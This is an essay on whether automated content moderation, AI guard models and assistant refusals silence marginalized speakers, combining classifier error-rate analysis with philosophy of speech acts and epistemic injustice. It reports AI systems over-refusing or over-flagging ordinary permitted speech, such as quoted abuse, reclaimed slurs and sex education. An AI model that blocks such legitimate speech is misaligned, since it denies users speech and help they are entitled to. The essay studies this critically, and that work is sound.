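# Do AI Refusals and Content Moderation Silence Marginalized Speakers or Help Them Speak?

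## Where AI systems stand between speakers and their audiences

Content moderation means deciding which speech an online service will carry. Large platforms increasingly use software to do this. Related software selects the web text used to train language models and determines which requests an AI assistant such as ChatGPT will answer. All of these systems stand between speakers and their potential audiences.

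People disagree about how AI refusals and content moderation affect marginalized speakers. A marginalized speaker belongs to a social group with less power or credibility than others, so audiences more easily ignore, misread or punish what that person says. Defenders and critics of moderation both argue in terms of silencing. Silencing is an unjust obstacle to speaking, to being understood as doing what one means to do by speaking, or to having one's words count.

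Jigsaw, the Google unit that built a toxicity detector called Perspective API, made the case for filtering by pointing to abuse. An earlier home page for the tool, *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*, stated that harassment silences important voices, "forcing already marginalized people offline". If that is right, a filter that removes threats and slurs keeps people in conversations they would otherwise leave.

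Critics reply that the same filter can remove the speech of the people it should protect. A woman who quotes an insult a stranger shouted at her, or a man who greets his friends with a slur that outsiders use against their group, posts text that closely resembles abuse. The digital-rights group EFF (2025) cited reports that automated mistakes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, included heavy censoring of LGBTQ+ content. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace both complaints to one cause. A system that identifies harm by its vocabulary will flag harmless speech that uses the same words (over-flagging) and miss abuse that doesn't (under-protection).

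### Four points of intervention

The earliest intervention happens before a model exists. Developers collect text from the public web and remove part of it with a pretraining filter, which is a word list or a classifier. The speakers at this stage are people who write web pages and forum posts. Human readers can still find the removed text online, but the model isn't trained on it, so the writers lose some influence on the model's later answers to users. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters, two of them word lists and two classifiers. One of the lists consists of sexual vocabulary, and a single match removes a text, whether it is pornography or sex education.

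A platform classifier acts on posts that people have written for others. Removing a post hides it from everyone on the platform, while demoting it, which means ranking it lower in feeds, reduces its audience, possibly without the author noticing. Software and people often share moderation. The social network Bluesky, for example, automates its labels for pornography, graphic media and self-harm but leaves "rude", "intolerance" and "threat" to human moderators, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Leaving a threat up can also silence people, because its target may stop posting.

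Companies place guard models around an assistant, which are language models that judge whether a post, a request or an answer breaks a written safety policy. A guard model can check both the user's message and the assistant's draft answer. Blocking the message prevents the user, as a speaker, from reaching the assistant, while blocking the answer prevents the user from reading it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes these checks as layers on top of the model's own training, and says such safety reasoning has used up to 16% of computing power in some recent launches.

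The last point is inside the assistant. Developers train the model itself to turn down certain requests, without relying on a separate program. A refusal may be open (hard) or take the form of an evasion, such as a needless question (soft). In both cases, the assistant has processed the request but does not give the user what they asked for. If the user wanted help with a complaint to a landlord or a speech to a city council, the landlord or the council may also get a weaker text, or none. Users often cannot tell a trained refusal from a guard model's block.

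### How a toxicity classifier works

People read many comments and mark each one as toxic or harmless. A program then adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match those marks as closely as possible. Given a new comment, the program returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the comment resembles the ones people marked as toxic.

The program never receives the rules that the human labellers followed. OpenAI explains that this kind of classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. If a word appears mostly in abusive examples, it raises the score of any text that contains it. Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, written by the developers of a set of open toxicity models, reports that the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%.

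*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) details further quirks of Perspective, for years the standard tool for scoring toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for labellers let them mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a comment. It also ignored who was speaking to whom, so an insult between strangers got the same score as the same words between friends.

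A score of 0.8 is also easy to misread, since it does not mean that the comment is severe or that four in five readers would object to it. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix found in no real comment section.

Operators have to pick a threshold to turn a score into an action, and in doing so they choose which mistakes to tolerate. The Coral Project's comment software, Talk, rejects any comment that Perspective scores above 0.8 unless the news site changes the setting. Many researchers have used 0.7, so a comment that scores 0.75 would count as toxic in their data but appear under Talk's default setting.

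### From word lists to written policies

Word lists are the oldest and crudest automated filters, and developers still use them on training data. Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia, was more flexible and free to use. It came to cover 18 languages, served publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media, and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. Developers also used it to build language models. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate finished models. Google and DeepMind were among the developers that used it for filtering. If Perspective misjudged a community's language, that language could therefore be removed from a model's training data, and the error could go undetected when developers used the same tool to evaluate the model.

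According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage and quota requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text so that researchers can keep studying it, and they ask Jigsaw to release the models and labelling guidelines.

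Its successors are mostly language models, and they differ in how they hold their rules. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compare several of them:

- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, sorts text into 14 hazard categories and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a category.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, takes a policy in ordinary English and computes the probability that the answer to "does this violate it?" is yes. Chance and Chang count anything above 0.5 as a violation.
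- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, returns yes-or-no verdicts without naming the rule behind them.
- OpenAI's moderation service publishes its categories and gives a score for each, but not the line at which a score becomes a violation.

Newer systems therefore still use a threshold, even where nobody outside can see it. *AdaGuard (2026)* groups Llama Guard with Perspective for another reason, which is that both use a fixed list of categories. More recent guard models produce a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and some accept whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text as inputs, so a developer can rewrite the policy without retraining the model. A forum for women in a particular trade could, in principle, write a policy that lets members quote the abuse they receive.

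How much this helps depends on the policy and the model. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's rules in varying detail and tested them on real posts. When given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number flagged. But a version of Llama Guard did much worse than the general model it was built on, even when given Bluesky's full policy. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy-reading model can still do worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and is too slow and costly to run on everything. In some domains, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts that model reviews, so harmful texts that the classifiers miss may never reach it.

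Written policies also shift the power to define harm to whoever writes the prompt, as Hartmann and colleagues observe. Operators rarely publish a history of their prompts.

Large platforms are also shifting moderation to AI. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta announced a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" in languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages. People will still write the policies and make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. The new tools use large language models, and Meta plans to rely less on outside moderators, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

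### Two error rates and the threshold between them

The standard measure of over-flagging is the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that a system marks as harmful. For under-protection, it is the false negative rate, the share of harmful items that the system misses.

Suppose Group A and Group B each post 10,000 harmless messages and 200 abusive ones. A detector catches 160 of the abusive messages from each group and misses 40, a false negative rate of 20%. It also flags 2% of Group A's harmless messages and 4% of Group B's, perhaps because Group B's everyday vocabulary looks more like the abusive examples in the training data. Harmless messages then make up 56% of Group A's flagged messages (200 of 360) and 71% of Group B's (400 of 560).

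Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, more than half of Group A's flagged messages are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber abusive ones by fifty to one.

Now suppose the operator raises the threshold, so the system acts only on messages with higher scores. It no longer acts on borderline messages, whether harmless or abusive. Say the false positive rates fall by half and the detector now catches 120 abusive messages per group.

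| Invented example | Group A, lower threshold | Group B, lower threshold | Group A, higher threshold | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| Abusive messages caught | 160 | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| Abusive messages missed | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless share of all flags | 56% | 71% | 45% | 63% |

The change lets through 300 more harmless messages and 80 more abusive ones. Group B gains the most in absolute numbers, but its harmless messages are still twice as likely as Group A's to be blocked. The table sorts messages by author, which is the right way to look for over-flagging but doesn't show whom the abuse targets. If most of the 80 extra abusive messages target members of Group B, the group can speak more freely but also receives more abuse. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a system less sensitive to avoid over-flagging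 a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A system that better distinguished abuse from harmless messages that resemble it would reduce both.

Real systems vary widely on this scale. Annotators working with Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of 1,000 random Bluesky posts unsafe, close to the proportion in the invented example. Bluesky's own moderation service wrongly flagged none of the posts but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.5 with the full policy, caught 67%, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless, which works out to about 15 of the roughly 970 harmless posts. Neither system flagged any of another 1,000 posts from verified organizations such as news media and government bodies, so how a detector handles institutional posts is poor evidence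 of how it treats ordinary people's posts.

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) announced that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content. He called this a tradeoff in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but take down fewer innocent people's posts. In its next integrity report, Meta claimed half as many mistakes but also reported a rise in violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also loosened some of its rules and cut back proactive scanning at the same time, so nobody can attribute either result to the higher confidence threshold alone.

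By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put enforcement precision, the share of its actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These are global averages. In the invented example at the lower threshold, the pooled figure would be 35%, which would not show that the detector was right 44% of the time about one group and 29% about the other.

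## What philosophers mean by silencing

Error rates measure how often a filter blocks harmless messages, not whether a removal, demotion or refusal silences the person who wrote the message. That depends on what silencing is. Philosophers have disagreed about this since the early 1990s, mostly over cases in which nobody stops the speaker from talking.

Censorship is the familiar kind of silencing. In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, Langton (2026) describes another kind, in which people can talk but lack the power to do something by talking. Langton models this power on legal powers as the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described them. For example, a person can change who will own a house by signing a will, but only if witnesses are present. If ordinary speech depends on such powers, people can lose them and still be free to say any words they like.

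### Austin's three acts

This way of thinking goes back to J. L. Austin, whose *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) treats speaking as a kind of action. Harris and McKinney, in *Speech-Act Theory*, illustrate it with the sentence "You can't park your car there." The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them. A neighbour might be describing the local bylaws, and a traffic officer might be giving an order. The perlocutionary act is the effect the speaker has by uttering them, such as getting the driver to move the car or making her lose her temper.

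Saying the right words is often not enough to perform the illocutionary act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that an attempt to bet misfires if no one accepts, and that only someone in the right position can excommunicate or appoint. Rae Langton's 1993 paper "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts", which began the modern debate, added cases in which the law denies that position to a whole group. Under apartheid, a Black South African could mark a ballot paper exactly as a white South African did, with the same intention, and still not have voted. In a country under Islamic law, a husband could divorce his wife by uttering a set formula, but a wife could not divorce her husband by uttering it.

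Langton used Austin's scheme to distinguish three kinds of silence. People who are too frightened to speak don't perform a locutionary act. People who argue but convince no one fail at the perlocutionary level. Other people say the right words and mean them but still don't perform the illocutionary act, which Langton called illocutionary disablement.

### A refusal that fails to be one

Langton's main example is the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's claim that pornography silences women. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts"*, the argument addresses only material that fits a definition MacKinnon helped draft for an Indianapolis ordinance, which described pornography as the graphic and sexually explicit subordination of women.

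Hornsby and Langton (1998), in *Free Speech and Illocution*, developed the argument further. It runs as follows:

1. A man makes a sexual advance. A woman says "no" and means to refuse.
2. The man does not recognize a refusal. He may think that a woman who says "no" really means "yes".
3. Refusing requires uptake, which is the hearer's recognition of the act that the speaker is performing.
4. There is no uptake, so the woman has not refused.
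5. If pornography has taught men to hear women in this way, it has helped to take from women the ability to refuse.

Langton compared the woman to an actor who sees a real fire in the theatre. The actor shouts "Fire!" and the audience admires the performance. The actor can shout louder and insist that the danger is real, but the audience could take those words as part of the play too.

Step 5 is conditional, and the debate in the philosophical papers is mostly about what would follow if it were true. Showing that pornography has this effect on men would take a different kind of evidence.

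The argument matters for free speech because it shows that liberty is at stake on both sides. Defenders of pornography had usually set the publisher's liberty against women's equality, and Langton replied that women's liberty to speak is at stake too. Hornsby and Langton stated the principle as "free speech includes free illocution" and noted that people who accept it need not favour censorship. The ordinances that MacKinnon campaigned for would have let individual citizens sue in civil court.

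Daniel Jacobson objected in a 1995 reply to Langton that the principle would protect far too much. Hiring someone to kill a spouse is an illocutionary act, and no liberal state protects it. *The Pragmatics of Linguistic Injustice* (Pennington 2017) reports the answer that some illocutionary acts, including refusing sex, deserve more protection than others. That seems right, but it means that not every loss of the ability to do something with words is silencing, so a theory has to say which losses count.

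### Does a refusal need a hearer who understands it?

Jacobson also attacked step 3. He argued that if a speech act fails whenever the hearer misunderstands it, then what we do with our words depends on other people's whims. He described an invitation from Sally to Bill that seems to succeed however Bill interprets it. He proposed that an utterance is a warning if a competent listener would take it as one, even if the actual listener does not.

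Jacobson's most serious objection concerned rape. If the woman has not refused, it may seem to follow that she has consented, and therefore that the man has not raped her. Jacobson rightly called that conclusion absurd.

Hornsby and Langton answer that it doesn't follow. Consenting requires an intention to consent, which the woman does not have, so a man's belief that she consented never makes it true. A court may still ask whether he was reckless in believing it, but that bears on his legal guilt, not on what she did. Sally's invitation does have uptake, because Bill recognizes that she means to invite him. Jacobson would need a case in which Bill does not recognize this, perhaps because he thinks the invitation reached him by mistake, and then it is natural to say that the invitation misfired. Hornsby and Langton also doubt that the competent listener adds anything. Such a listener is presumably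 someone who would recognize what the speaker intends, which brings back P. F. Strawson's older view that a speaker need only aim at uptake. They accept that speakers depend on their hearers, which Pennington, summarizing the reply, describes as an unavoidable drawback of communication.

Bird (2002), in *Illocutionary Silencing*, took the opposing view on step 3. He argued that refusing is like inviting and surrendering, which people can do whether or not anyone grasps it. He also discussed a burglar who reads a warning sign and disregards it as insincere, but has still been warned. Mary Kate McGowan and her co-authors agreed in 2011 that the sign warned him, but denied that this counts against the uptake requirement, because the burglar understands that the sign is meant as a warning and just doesn't believe it. *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal* (2011) defended Hornsby and Langton's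 position against Bird at length.

Much of this dispute is about what "refuse" means. Jacobson and Bird build on the fact that in ordinary English we can say "she refused, but he didn't realize". Hornsby and Langton allow for this usage. They explain that by performing an illocutionary act they mean what the philosopher John Searle called fully succeeding in it, and that Langton's earlier statement that the woman does not refuse should be read this way. On that reading, both sides can agree that she did everything a person can do to refuse and that he failed to recognize it. They still disagree about whether his recognition is part of the act of refusing or should have followed from it.

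### Unfair failures of communication

Ishani Maitra's "Silencing Speech" (2009) avoids the dispute by asking what it takes to communicate, drawing on Paul Grice's analysis of meaning. Klieber (2024), in *Silencing Conversational Silences*, explains the account with Maitra's example, in which Ben offers Amy coffee and she says no. Amy intends Ben to believe that she doesn't want coffee, to recognize that she intends this, and to have that recognition as a reason to believe it.

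Maitra counts the exchange as successful if Ben satisfies Amy's last two intentions. He may think that she is lying and that she would love a coffee, as long as he sees what she is trying to tell him. In Maitra's words, "communicative success comes cheaply". A speaker suffers communicative disablement when her audience does not satisfy those two intentions.

The failure must also be unfair. If a passing lorry drowns out Amy's answer, it has not silenced her in Maitra's sense. People use speech to get what they need, to defend themselves and to share what they know, and silencing wrongs them by unfairly depriving them of those benefits. Klieber extends the account to people who communicate by saying nothing. A listener who has already decided what a person is like can misread her silence as easily as her words. A friend of Klieber's, the only woman in an undergraduate class, spoke often, and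 a male classmate later told her that even "her silence was incredibly arrogant".

Maitra's account explains the case in which the man doesn't grasp the woman's "no," but it has more trouble with one in which he grasps it and carries on. Schiller's *Illocutionary Harm* discusses two cases from the philosopher Hesni that differ only in this respect. In one, a man does not see that a woman is trying to refuse. In the other, he sees it, decides that deep down she wants to have sex with him, and acts as though she had said nothing. Hesni thinks the same explanation should cover both. In each case the man treats the woman as though she lacks the standing to refuse, which Hesni calls illocutionary frustration.

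McGowan widens the list of things that a hearer can fail to recognize. A man may realize that a woman is refusing but think she is insincere and only showing the modesty expected of her. Or he may fail to recognize that she has the authority to turn him down. In both cases he knows which act she is attempting, but his failure to recognize her sincerity or authority still defeats it.

Laura Caponetto builds on this in a general definition of illocutionary silencing published in 2021. For Caponetto, speech acts are social because their success depends on the speaker's intentions, the conventions the speaker uses, and partly on how the hearer recognizes the act or takes it up. Caponetto also spells out what it means for silencing to happen systematically. This matters because misunderstandings are common in ordinary conversation and most of them wrong nobody. A man who misses one woman's hint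 because he is tired has made a mistake, but if different men keep making the same mistake with women for the same reason, it puts women at a disadvantage as a group.

Even a regular pattern of failed uptake isn't necessarily unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who breaks his promises so often that his community stops accepting them. He can still say "I promise", but he no longer manages to promise anything. He fails every time, but he brought it on himself. Pennington argues on similar grounds that failed uptake is unjust only when it is connected to an unjust state of affairs and to the speaker's subordination.

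Schiller explains silencing in terms of what speakers are entitled to. Suppose Ian tells Steph in Portuguese that there are fresh bagels in the next room, although she speaks no Portuguese and he has no reason to think she does. She learns nothing, but he has no grounds for complaint. Schiller distinguishes two ways of wronging a speaker who has not made Ian's mistake. In denial, the speaker meets every condition for the speech act, but the hearer withholds the result she is owed. In incapacitation, someone or something stops her from meeting those conditions. Langton's Black South African voter seems to fit the second description, since the law had removed his standing to vote before he reached the ballot box.

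### When the words become a different act

In Langton's example, the woman's words fail to be the act she intended. Quill Kukla argued in 2014 that a speaker's words may also become a different act from the one intended, and called this wrong "discursive injustice." Kukla's best-known example is Celia, a floor manager in a factory where nearly all the workers are men. Celia has the authority to give orders and gives them in the usual words and tone. Because she is a woman, the workers take her orders as requests. People may decline a request, and they expect thanks for granting one. When Celia reacts as a manager would to ignored orders, the workers think she is rude.

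Celia has therefore done something with her words, but less than she was entitled to do. Speaking more clearly would not help her, because she already follows the conventions that work for male managers.

Kukla's argument relies on a stronger notion of uptake than the one in step 3. de Gaynesford (2023), in *Who whom?*, defines uptake as recognizing the force that a speech act has, and adds that nobody can recognize what isn't there. By that definition, the factory workers give Celia no uptake. For Kukla, uptake is what Schiller quotes as "enacted recognition", which is how hearers treat the utterance, and their treatment helps determine which act it is. The worry about rape is therefore stronger against Kukla than it was against Hornsby and Langton. If hearers help determine which act a speaker performs, a man might turn a woman's "no" into consent. Harrison and Tanter (2024), in *Whose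 Uptake Matters?*, take up this problem for theories on which uptake largely determines the act. One can accept that Celia suffers an injustice without accepting Kukla's explanation of it. Even if she did give orders, the workers wronged her by treating them as requests.

Pennington prefers to locate the fault in the listener and calls it illocutionary deafening, but admits the term is unfortunate because it casts deafness as an inability to understand. In one case, a Black man restrained in the back of a police car says "I can't breathe". The officer assumes the man is a criminal and that criminals will say anything to avoid jail, so he hears a trick instead of a plea for medical help. Pennington attributes the error to a cultural script, a shared expectation about how people of a certain kind behave. Following the script does not excuse the officer, who remains responsible if the man dies.

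### Understood and still shut out

In the cases so far, hearers fail to recognize something. It is less clear whether speakers can be silenced when their hearers understand them, since everyone fails to persuade at times. Spewak fully accepts this objection in *Perlocutionary Silencing*. A person can assert something without convincing anyone, or invite friends to dinner and eat alone, without being silenced. A listener who offers a good counterexample defeats the speaker's purpose fairly.

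Spewak nevertheless thinks that some failures of this kind are silencing, because people who take part in a conversation are entitled to a certain influence over where it goes, and illegitimately depriving them of it silences them. In one of Spewak's cases, a class is discussing *Frankenstein* and a female student suggests exploring Frankenstein's motivation. The teacher says, "We'll return to that," but doesn't intend to, because he thinks that she, as a woman, couldn't discuss it usefully. He understands that she is making a suggestion, and even replies to it, but he denies her the influence that a member of the class should have. Spewak contrasts her with a woman in a business meeting whose idea gets no response until a man repeats it and receives the credit. Her colleagues never registered that she had asserted anything, so her failure is illocutionary.

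In another case, a questioner keeps a speaker from finishing an argument. The speaker proposes a universal basic income of $1,000 a month and says it would reduce depression. The questioner asks whether depression is a real issue, then suggests that drug companies invented it, then demands citations. Each question is acceptable on its own, but together they keep the speaker from defending the original proposal, which anyone who makes an assertion has to be able to do. Spewak uses this account to argue that the slogans "All Lives Matter" and "Not All Men" silence, respectively, Black Lives Matter and women who describe sexual harassment.

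The account depends heavily on the word "illegitimately", because teachers have to cut off some suggestions and hard questions are part of any serious argument. In the *Frankenstein* case, Spewak makes the silencing illegitimate by stipulating that the teacher is prejudiced, but in a real classroom the student would see only that he never came back to her point.

### Credibility, concepts and self-censorship

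Other accounts start from knowledge instead of action. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Her central example is the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the white jurors understand Robinson's testimony but disbelieve it because he is Black.

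Maitra would not count this as communicative disablement, since Robinson gets his meaning across. Fricker would say that the jurors have wronged him as someone who knows things. The two accounts therefore describe different failures, but they can overlap. If prejudice is strong enough, people stop asking members of a group what they know, and the group never gets to testify. Fricker treats this as silencing too. Parlanti (2021) notes that criticism from Jacobson and others led Langton to examine what her theory had in common with Fricker's.

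Fricker's other main category, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves people unfairly unable to make sense of their experience or to make others understand it. For example, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not explain why she had left and put down personal reasons. The authorities turned her down. Women who met to discuss such experiences later settled on the name "sexual harassment". Wood had known what was happening to her, but she and the officials had lacked a shared term for that kind of wrong. Fricker traces such gaps to no single culprit, but to the exclusion of some groups from work that shapes shared concepts, such as law, journalism and scholarship.

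Kristie Dotson (2011) describes two ways of silencing testimony. Testimonial quieting occurs when an audience fails to recognize the speaker as someone who knows things. Dotson draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued that stereotypes of Black women in the United States lead others to discount them as knowers. Testimonial smothering happens earlier, when the speaker sees that her listeners are unable or unwilling to take in what she might say and limits her testimony to what they can handle.

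One of Dotson's examples is an encounter the writer Cassandra Byers Harvin had in a public library. A white woman asked what she was working on, and Harvin, who is Black, said she was researching how to raise Black sons in this society. The woman asked how that was any different from raising white sons. Harvin judged from the question and its tone that an honest answer would be pointless, so she pretended to be short of time and ended the conversation.

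For Dotson, keeping quiet counts as smothering one's testimony only under three conditions. The content must be risky to share, the audience must show that it can't take the content in properly, and that inability must stem, or appear to stem, from pernicious ignorance, which is ignorance that is reliable and harmful in the circumstances. De Gaynesford adds a contrasting case. An aid worker who has spent two years in a poor community gives a full talk about it at home but a much shorter one to the community itself, because facing its members makes her realize how little she understands them. She silences herself because of her own shortcomings, whereas Harvin did so because of someone else's.

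Smothering is also hard to observe because, as de Gaynesford remarks, self-silencing leaves few traces. The woman in the library presumably never knew that she had missed anything.

### What a case has to show

The accounts have different criteria for silencing, so the same incident can count as silencing under one account but not another. The table lists these criteria. Caponetto's definition elaborates McGowan's account, so it has no row of its own.

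| Account | What the speaker loses | Who or what blocks it | Must it be systematic? | What makes it unjust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illocutionary silencing (Langton, Hornsby) | The intended act, such as refusing | Hearers who don't recognize the act | Yes | A link to the speaker's subordination, as Pennington argues |
| Communicative disablement (Maitra) | The hearer's grasp of what the speaker means | The intended audience | Yes, on Spewak's reading | Unfair loss of the benefits of speech |
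| Illocutionary frustration (Hesni) | Treatment as someone with the standing to perform the act | Hearers, whether or not they recognize the act | The definition doesn't require it | The speaker has the standing that hearers deny her |
| Other recognition failures (McGowan) | Recognition as sincere or as having authority | Hearers | Yes, on Spewak's reading | Interference without a legitimate reason |
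| Discursive injustice (Kukla) | The act the speaker was entitled to perform, which becomes a different one | Hearers' treatment of the words | The cause is social identity, so it tends to recur | The speaker has the standing and follows the conventions |
| Perlocutionary silencing (Spewak) | Influence on a conversation the speaker has joined | Another participant | The definition doesn't require it | No legitimate reason for overriding the speaker |
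| Testimonial injustice (Fricker) | Deserved credibility | A prejudiced hearer | No, but the central cases are | Prejudice |
| Hermeneutical injustice (Fricker) | The means to understand or explain an experience | A gap in shared concepts | No, but the central cases are | Exclusion from shaping those concepts |
| Testimonial quieting (Dotson) | Recognition as someone who knows | The audience | A single instance is possible; a practice must recur | Pernicious ignorance |
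| Testimonial smothering (Dotson) | Testimony the speaker would otherwise give | The speaker, in response to the audience | A single instance is possible; a practice must recur | Pernicious ignorance |

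## Whether a removal, a demotion or a refusal silences in these senses

Philosophers developed these accounts to describe people talking to other people. On a platform, a company's software stands between speakers and their hearers, and in a chat window the speaker talks to the software itself. The accounts therefore need some adjustment to fit a deleted post, a demoted post, friendly banter that a filter flags as hate, or an assistant that declines to help with a letter.

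### A deleted post

Langton borrows a distinction from Hart that gives a first test. Someone who breaks a rule that forbids something commits a violation and may face a penalty, while someone who doesn't meet the conditions of a rule that confers a power does nothing wrong, but the attempt doesn't count. In 2010, two men in Britain could exchange wedding vows without breaking any law, but they would not have been married.

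A platform that deletes a post is penalizing the author for what it judges to be a breach of its rules against certain speech, and it often adds a strike that counts towards suspension. If the deletion is unjust, it silences the author in the most familiar way, and people can object to it without using speech-act theory.

The theory helps describe what happens when software blocks a post before anyone reads it. Suppose a woman posts a warning about a man who harasses people at her station, and a filter blocks the post because it quotes what he shouted. If warning requires uptake, as Hornsby and Langton hold, she has not fully succeeded in warning anyone. But nobody has misunderstood her, and her neighbours would have taken the post as a warning if they had seen it.

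Maitra's account fits this case better, because it requires only that the intended audience unfairly missed the speaker's meaning. Maitra's passing lorry drowns out a speaker by chance, but a filter that blocks one group's harmless posts twice as often as everyone else's is unfair to that group. Blocking a real threat is not unfair, because the person who made it had no fair claim to deliver it. If forty neighbours read the warning before the platform took it down, she did warn those forty, and the deletion only kept the warning from later readers.

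### A demoted post

The philosopher Étienne Brown calls secret demotion "hidden moderation" in *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Hidden moderation occurs when a platform limits the spread of a post it considers undesirable or close to breaking the rules, and doesn't tell the author. The platform may stop recommending the post, or detach it from its hashtag so that people who search for the hashtag don't find it. It may also show a comment only to the person who wrote it.

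Platforms admit that they demote some posts. Meta describes "reducing the spread of problematic content that does not violate our policies", and TikTok keeps some posts out of its main feed and may make them harder to find in search. Users therefore know about the practice but usually don't know whether it has affected their own posts.

Most demoted posts still get some uptake. Someone whose protest reaches forty people instead of four thousand has still protested, but with less influence. Some acts need particular hearers, though. An invitation to a vigil, for example, fails if it reaches nobody in the city. A comment that only its author can see has no audience. Its author is in the same position as the author of a deleted post, except that she doesn't know to try again elsewhere.

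Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that demotion is interference and needs justification just as removal does. He relies on Bonotti and Seglow (2022), who in *Freedom of speech* base free speech on the recognition that speakers grant each other. They distinguish the right to speak from the opportunity to use it, and hold that speech has value for a speaker only if it has "the potential for uptake". Brown adds that few people want to express themselves alone in a forest. If most of the value of free speech lies in communicating, making a post very hard to see does much the same damage as deleting it.

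Brown adds two limits. Nobody is owed a large audience, because other users are free to ignore what bores them. And a platform does not penalize an author when its ranking algorithm shows a post to few people because it predicts that few will engage with it, so it is harder to say the platform has wronged anyone. Brown still sees a democratic problem, since citizens need a meaningful chance to influence politics and the top 1% of authors on Twitter received 80% of views. But democracy requires that chance in society at large, not on any one platform, so he would look to measures such as antitrust law and public grants for alternative forums.

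The second limit is less secure than the first. A ranking model could learn from readers' clicks that people scroll past posts in a certain dialect, and then show those posts to fewer people. Brown's definition would not count this as moderation, yet the people who wrote the posts lose the same readers they would have lost to a penalty. New Left Review's *Loose Threads* discusses a similar difficulty. The philosopher Caroline West imagined a government that lets citizens say what they like but prevents others from understanding them. One might reply that this infringes free speech only because a definite agent does it on purpose, and that nobody's freedom suffers when the causes are many and diffuse. Millions of readers who each scroll past a post are not a definite agent in the way that a platform demoting it is, although the company chose to rank posts by what readers do.

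Secrecy also makes silencing harder to identify, because several definitions count a failure as silencing only if it is systematic, and hidden demotion conceals the evidence of a pattern. Brown points out that queer users, Black Lives Matter supporters, pro-Palestinian activists and American conservatives have all complained of secret suppression, and outsiders can rarely check. Journalists at The Markup looked for signs that Instagram suppressed war images from pro-Palestinian accounts more than those from pro-Israeli ones and found none, but Meta's staff could settle the question far more easily. Brown argues that hidden moderation wrongs the whole public, because citizens have a duty to help make institutions fair and can't do so without seeing who is penalized. He would let users see the history of moderation on a post or account, with exceptions for cases such as an adult who keeps trying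 to befriend children.

### Banter taken for hate

Suppose a man greets his friends with a slur they have reclaimed. A classifier flags the greeting, and the platform deletes it and tells him he has broken its rules on hate speech. This looks like the case of Celia, the floor manager whose workers took her orders as requests. He followed his friends' conventions and was entitled to use the word among them, but the platform treated his greeting as an attack.

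Celia, however, was talking to her workers. With a removal, a demotion or a refusal, it isn't obvious who the hearer is, and there are at least three candidates.

The first is the classifier, which scores how closely a text resembles toxic examples. That is not the same as recognizing an act, so a classifier that wrongly flags a text hasn't misunderstood the speaker. This is harder to say of guard models that reason in words, since their output might include the claim that the user is demeaning a protected group, which reads like a misinterpretation. But a theory of silencing doesn't have to settle whether software can interpret anyone, because there are people on both sides of the software.

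The company is a better candidate, because its staff chose the rule and the threshold, and it sends the notice and records the strike. Kukla holds that uptake consists in how hearers treat an utterance, and the company treats this one as hate speech.

The remaining candidates are the man's friends. If they saw the greeting before it disappeared, they took it as a greeting, so it succeeded between him and them. The company resembles a prison censor who opens a letter and mistakes a joke for a threat. The joke wasn't addressed to the censor, and if the letter arrives, it is still a joke to the person who receives it.

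Discursive injustice therefore describes the platform's verdict better than it describes the man's conversation with his friends, from which the post was simply deleted. The platform's system counts the post as hate speech, and enough such verdicts can get his account closed, whatever his friends say.

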